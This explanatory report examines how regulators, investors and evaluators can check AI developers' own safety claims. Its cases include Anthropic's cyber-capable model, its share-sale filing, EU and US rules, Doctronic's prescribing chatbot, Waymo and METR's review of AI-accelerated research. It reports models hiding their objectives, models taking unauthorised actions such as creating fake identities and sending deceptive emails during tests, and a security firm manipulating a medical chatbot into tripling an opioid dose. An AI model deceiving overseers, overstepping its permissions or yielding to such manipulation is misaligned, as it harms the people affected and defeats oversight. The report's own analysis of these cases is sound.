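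AISI tested the model separately and published its findings within a week. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's hardest set of short security exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

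Outside evidence therefore supports the claim that the model was a real advance. It is harder to say whether it was dangerous enough to justify keeping it from the public. A few weeks later, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level on its security tests, and OpenAI was already selling that model to the public with safeguards against misuse. The two companies had comparable results but made opposite decisions about release, and each decision suited that company's business. Tests of what a model can do don't show how well its safeguards work or how much risk is tolerable, and the developers made both judgments themselves.

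Competitors disputed how unusual Mythos Preview was. AISLE, a start-up that sells its own service for finding software flaws, reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had shown those models the relevant piece of code, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a whole program, which is most of the work.

Defenders have been slower to see the promised benefit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so by its count only about 4% had been repaired.

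This is a fair criticism of any claim that Glasswing has already made software much safer. It is weaker evidence about whether the flaws are real, because the count does not separate false alarms from real flaws that may be waiting for an overworked volunteer to fix them. The ledger also can't be a full record of what the model has achieved. Mozilla announced in April that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's total, so the ledger either omits some repairs or counts them differently. Repairs are a better measure of public protection than discoveries, which Anthropic's announcement had led with.

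### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale, on 19 November, raised more than $81 billion, the most of any initial share sale.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety on its cover as part of what investors are buying. The company describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and against its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

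Anthropic's reputation for safety also helps it hire. The news site The State of AI argues that talk of extinction has worked as "product differentiation" for the company. Its example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon resigned in September over safety concerns.

The rest of the document is much less reassuring, and roughly 90 of its 300 pages are about risk. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. The company also says its most capable models have shown abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. A system card usually presents such a finding next to the safeguards meant to contain it, but here it appears with the admission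 that the safeguards are incomplete, so a reader can see how much depends on them.

Anthropic also warns in its S-1 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. It was in effect telling investors that the evidence behind its future safety claims could become less reliable.

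Readers disagree about how frank the filing's risk disclosures are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording supports his second point, and it gives investors a milder warning than Amodei, the chief executive, had given the public. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the corresponding passage in the filing begins "Concerns have been raised".

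The length of the risk section is weak evidence of candour, because a company may be sued if it leaves a risk out of its prospectus and the risk comes true. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University complains that Anthropic describes these dangers only as risks to itself. The filing mentions excessive reliance on AI once and does not discuss the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants a second document on risks to the public, and compiles a register of AI harms that could be used in it. The complaint about the prospectus is accurate, but this focus is expected in a document meant to protect investors. As a public benefit corporation, however, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, and Chakravorti finds that those reports describe effort instead of results.

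The filing's firmest commitments concern who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would let the people whose wealth depends most on the company's success override a body set up to be disinterested.

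The plans for safety work are more conditional. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. It would slow the growth of its models' abilities only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Investors also had one outside opinion to consult, since METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had assessed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report before the share sale.

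### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

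Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the three charges CAIS made when it announced the statement. The first, which is well supported, is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but pitches it to investors as an advantage. Mowshowitz had reached the same conclusion three weeks earlier, describing self-improvement as the core business plan in the prospectus and noting Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

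The second charge is also true. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that the change came in the same month as a $30 billion funding round, and that the rating group SaferAI had already lowered its grade for Anthropic's risk management twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The timing does not prove that investors asked for the change. The word "quietly" in the statement is wrong, because Anthropic published the new policy and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained it to *Time* magazine, arguing that stopping alone would help no one while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic replaced the promise with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

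CAIS's third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, and the record on this is mixed. In 2024, Anthropic asked for changes that made a California safety bill less strict, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, it endorsed a milder successor, which became law.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a general defence of the company that an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune. The spokesperson said that the company remained true to its vision and that its aim was "a race to the top on safety", in which Anthropic would show that a careful company could succeed commercially and "make safety something on which AI companies compete". The spokesperson did not answer the three charges one by one, but Anthropic openly concedes here that it uses safety to compete. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether customers can tell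 real safety from a good safety reputation, and they rarely can without outside checks.

The critics have interests as well. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, signed as head of another AI company, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, runs a company that designs AI chips. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, became an adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. Most signatories are academics with nothing obvious to gain, and the charges can be judged on the public record regardless of who makes them. But the breadth of the coalition is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because people who think AI is moving far too fast and people who think it should move faster can agree that a company's advertising is hypocritical without agreeing on how dangerous its models are.

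### When a safety position costs business

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a company treats safety only as marketing, to be abandoned as soon as it loses money. The US military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. Officials replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

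Anthropic sued, and in August a district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, according to Nolan's article on the prospectus. But in September a divided appeals panel left the designation in place, and Anthropic now wants all of that court's judges to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also expects its views to cause further trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, notes that Anthropic lists investigations and worse treatment in government contracts among the possible results, and says that it will continue its political advocacy.

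Anthropic kept to this position after it was clearly expensive, which is hard to explain if the company cares only about its image. How much it cost is less certain. In a March 2026 court filing, Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, but the company was asking a judge for relief and had reason to give a high figure. The dispute also brought in customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second.

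OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company amended it.

The Pentagon case shows that Anthropic was sincere about two limits on how customers may use its models, but it gives little reason to trust the company's test results. A developer can refuse to drop a limit on autonomous weapons and still choose benchmarks that make its models look good.

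A company can also drop a position it held sincerely. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and it adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Later that year, it withdrew from bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles and partly because it lacked some required government certifications. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

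## How does a developer's own evidence enter regulatory decisions?

Regulators also depend on developers' research, and they usually know much less about a model than the company that built it. How far this exposes them to bias depends on what the company must hand over. A drug company seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) submits records of individual patients, and the agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis or try a different one. A regulator that receives only the company's conclusions can check that they are complete and consistent, but it can't see which patients the company excluded or which measures it dropped.

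Under most AI laws now in force, developers give regulators conclusions, such as a summary of tests or a signed declaration. Some of these laws also let officials demand the underlying data, usually after the product is on the market.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets legal requirements such as those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For some types of system, the assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

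| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully follows official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

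The EU set these dates in a 2026 amendment, partly because the technical standards were late. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. So if a company advertises today that its hiring software has passed the Act's conformity assessment, that assessment was voluntary, and the company probably did it itself.

When the maker does the assessment, it reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to see the evidence first. The maker must keep the documents for ten years and authorities can ask for them, so the check on the maker is the threat of a later inspection. The maker also makes the first decision about whether the strict rules apply. If it concludes that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does a narrow preparatory task, it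 records its reasons and skips the assessment.

A notified body can examine the data used to train and test the system, ask for further tests, and run its own if the maker's are inadequate. It can also get access to the model itself if it can't verify compliance any other way. Its staff must not have helped design the system or advised the maker on it, but the maker still chooses the body and pays its fee. For biometric systems, the EU in effect requires this closer check only of makers that don't follow the standards.

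### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not go through conformity assessment, but their developers have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Developers must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks if a model is powerful enough to pose them, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

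A developer can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to try to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

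A signature proves only that a company has promised to follow the Code, not that it has kept the promise or that its models are safe. Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, according to the Code itself. Signing still helps a company, because the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other developers could expect more requests for information. Meta's refusal to sign is equally weak evidence that its models are dangerous, since Meta must comply with the Act either way.

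Under the safety chapter, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, with its risk assessment and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can miss frequent errors. If the company had scored one answer in five wrongly, five random samples would include no wrongly scored answers about a third of the time (0.8^5).

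The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets certain conditions. It can also proceed without one if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

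The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, although a developer that offers little access or sets a tight deadline will find fewer of them. The first is more troubling. To skip the outside check, a developer must show that its new model is no more dangerous than an old one, and it makes that comparison itself. A weak internal test could therefore both understate a risk and remove the evaluator who might have noticed it. The AI Office is the main protection against this, because it can choose to demand documents, appoint independent experts or test the model itself, and so get the data as well as the developer's conclusions.

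### California and New York

American state laws rely mainly on publication. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With every new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

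The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But no state official has to approve the framework, rerun a test or judge whether the risk is acceptable.

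New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with text close to California's. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* describes the result as "mandatory safety duties out, transparency requirements in". New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

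Incident reports are the most useful part of both laws for a sceptical regulator because they describe events that a company could not choose in advance, although the company still decides whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. The laws may not last, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

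### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government has no general law on advanced AI models, but it tests them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with the leading developers that let it examine models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to older partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

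CAISI produces its own evidence. Developers frequently give it versions of a model with reduced safeguards, or none, so its testers can find capabilities that the safeguards could hide. Some of the testing can be done in classified settings. But developers' agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and NIST describes the results as supporting "voluntary product improvements". CAISI is also supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in the government, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

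Testing without safeguards is also risky. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave two models internet access with key cyber-safety filters switched off, and they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. This supports developers' argument that outside testing needs tight security, though models also broke into other companies' systems during developers' own tests that summer.

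On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a more formal review, in which companies would voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period is 30 days, down from 90 in the previous draft. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. CAISI has no role in the order, and the Commerce Department would not tell Axios why. One expert told Axios that developers' "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities" made it more important for the government to be able to test models itself.

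Officials finished the framework in August and showed it to a few companies, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. Nolan's sources said that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During a review, the developer's staff may have only limited access to the model.

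Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Classifying a test can be reasonable, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, and some questions would help a weapon-maker. Those reasons do not apply to the rules about which models need review or what happens after a bad result. If those rules are secret, a customer cannot tell what it means when a developer says that the government reviewed its model.

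The process is also less voluntary than the order suggests. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the result to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". A developer in that position has a strong reason to satisfy officials, but outsiders can't see what evidence satisfied them.

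### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

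The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The promises had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31 and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish.

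These promises go further than California's law, which doesn't require an outside evaluator. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working, and weak controls can work exactly as designed. The auditor also reports to the company's own board committee. That could help directors who are getting an overly optimistic account from managers, but the government receives no data or conclusions unless the company decides to share them.

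Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start", but many campaigners had already asked for more. Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued in a letter to Senate leaders, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". That requirement would stop a company from cancelling an audit it expected to fail. The coalition also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set the standards that auditors apply, which would stop a company from passing an audit against a standard it wrote for itself.

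### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, before Congress as of early December 2026, that would go beyond voluntary testing. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

The three proposals differ most in who would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Evaluators who work there every day could see failed tests and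 abandoned measurements that never reach a report. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act is designed to let the government itself see this kind of unreported work.

The bills also give the evidence different weight. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a missing or unconvincing test would delay the launch. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, its July version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would have made the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. SAFE would require models to meet government standards, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is long enough for several generations of AI models.

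### Doctronic in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The start-up Doctronic runs the service. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets officials waive state laws for companies with promising technology. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

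Doctronic supported its application to Utah with its own comparison of its AI and human clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. The same figure appears in a 2025 preprint by the company's researchers, which also reports that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the disagreements preferred the AI's answer in 36% of them and the clinician's in 9%, and judged the rest about equal. The researchers also used a language model to help decide what counted as a match.

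A 99.2% agreement rate means that the AI and the clinician disagreed in four of the 500 cases, or 0.8%. With so few disagreements, the true disagreement rate is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2%, which corresponds to between 200 and 2,000 disagreements in 100,000 similar cases. Some of those disagreements would be the clinician's mistake, and the two could also agree on a bad plan.

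The study's bigger weakness is that it tested a different task. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, whereas someone who wants a renewal already has a diagnosis and a medicine. Most renewals are fine, but a few are dangerous because the patient has developed a side effect or started another drug that interacts with the first. If a doctor would refuse two requests in every 100, a program that approved everything would agree with the doctor 98% of the time and miss every dangerous case. Utah needed to know how many unsafe renewals the AI catches, and a high rate of agreement in urgent care does not measure that.

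The state did add conditions. The programme covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they go through, and the company had to take out malpractice insurance for the AI. This review is better evidence than the original study because it concerns real renewals, but it is still small. If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still plausibly be up to about 1.2% (by the usual rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases). A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear.

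The value of the review also depends on what the state receives. If officials get each request with both the AI's decision and the doctor's, they can see how the AI handled the difficult cases and ask another doctor to judge those cases. They can't do this with only a percentage, such as the 99.2%.

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the programme from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The programme's own oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors. Doctors have a financial interest too, because a cheap automated service competes with them for paid work. But they object on the right grounds, because judging whether a renewal is safe takes medical knowledge. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that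 AI prescribing could be acceptable if the AI had to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

In March 2026, Mindgard, an outside security company, reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into repeating false claims about vaccines and tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin in a patient's notes. Utah's programme excludes opioids, so this attack could not have produced an OxyContin renewal there. Mindgard sells security testing, so it too gains from finding alarming flaws. But the result shows that people can deliberately mislead the underlying system, which a comparison based on ordinary patients would not reveal.

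### Waymo in California

The self-driving car company Waymo has much stronger evidence than Doctronic, and outsiders can check more of it. Its staff publish studies comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, and the company cites these studies when it seeks permission to operate. According to Fortune's November 2026 article on Waymo's crash record, the latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, over which Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

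Waymo's researchers published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, with data from 56.7 million miles. They calculate Waymo's crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to the federal road-safety agency by the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. They calculate the human rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, giving more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people don't report to the police.

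That last adjustment favours Waymo, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it. An 82% reduction puts Waymo's rate at 18% of the human rate. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about a third lower, so Waymo's would be about 26% of it (0.18 divided by 0.68). The unadjusted comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even minor crashes.

Outside researchers can repeat much of Waymo's comparison with human drivers. The federal crash reports are public, Waymo publishes its crash data and mileage, and the human figures come from government records. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo wrote with the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Claims are a useful second source because the people making them have no reason to protect Waymo, although Waymo's involvement means the study is not independent.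 Outsiders still have to trust the company for the exact mileage and for anything that only the cars recorded, such as near misses.

There is also too little data on deaths. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to kill about three in 270 million miles, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026) explains that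 the order covers Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it stopped its freeway rides in other states while it evaluated its performance.

Waymo's reply and its 82% figure can both be true, and the DMV can still have been right. A car that drives into a construction site and hits nobody doesn't count as an injury crash, but it could easily have killed a road worker. The 82% is also an average across different kinds of driving, and most of the miles behind it were on slower city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. A study can show that a fleet is much safer than human drivers overall without showing that it can handle a closed lane at 65 miles an hour.

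The DMV's permit process relies heavily on the manufacturer, which must describe its testing and certify that it considers its vehicles safe for the roads where they will operate before it can carry the public. The November decision relied instead on what the cars had done. By then, Waymo had made corrections and accepted restrictions after earlier incidents, but its cars had continued to enter construction zones. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year.

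The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The DMV must therefore eventually decide whether the next correction works. If the DMV receives only Waymo's assurance and a summary of tests, it will rely on the same kind of evidence that failed before. If it had the cars' recordings, it could ask outside engineers to test the new software on the closures that the old software got wrong and on others that Waymo did not choose.

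## What did an outside check of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report find?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a claim about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic stated this more firmly in the public report than in a private version. METR, a non-profit outside evaluator, read the private version, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and on 5 November published part of what it found.

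The speed of a developer's research matters for safety because, if models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could emerge faster than people can test for them. Anthropic covers this risk in a section of its reports called "Risks from automated R&D" (research and development).

### The February report

METR (2026) had already reviewed that section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

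METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because its own tests had since suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility that had become the main question by August.

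### Public and private wording

Anthropic published the next report on 14 August. The 186-page document covered February to July, according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for misuse. It rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", with less confidence than before, and its best tests had become too easy to measure further progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

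In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with disclosing much that it did not have to. He found the report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers who have only the public report can't test that presumption, but METR could test part of it.

Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly 2 would have informed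 readers better.

The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, so a reader of the public report would have thought the question settled. If the figure of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, about the same as METR's later benchmark estimate, the chance that the real speed-up exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic would have put the chance lower because it believed its estimate erred on the high side, but it still called the possibility "plausible".

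Nobody outside Anthropic knows why the wording differed. Competitive secrecy is a weak explanation, because the public version already included the approximate size of the speed-up, and saying it might be slightly larger would have told rivals little more. The company may have wanted to reassure the public, or an editor may just have shortened a complicated passage.

### The early warning threshold

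The number mattered because Anthropic has long treated a doubling as a warning sign. Its March 2025 safety policy described "dramatic acceleration" as two years of average past progress in a single year. A reader who knew the policy could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company had not reached that pace.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

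Some people at METR held stronger views. Before the August report came out, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had argued from Anthropic's public figures that the speed-up of its researchers was plausibly greater than 2, though others at METR disagreed. In November, Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.)

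A developer's conflict of interest matters most when a result is this close to a threshold. No choice of words or method would have moved a speed-up of 1.2 or 4 across the threshold of 2, but at 1.97, a small decision about which data to include could have. In August, Anthropic made all of those decisions itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its review together with its longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Work on the study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power for training, headcount and AI use.

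The data went well beyond what developers publish. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it included measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR also learned when each new model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. That date is useful because a model can help with research inside the company for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

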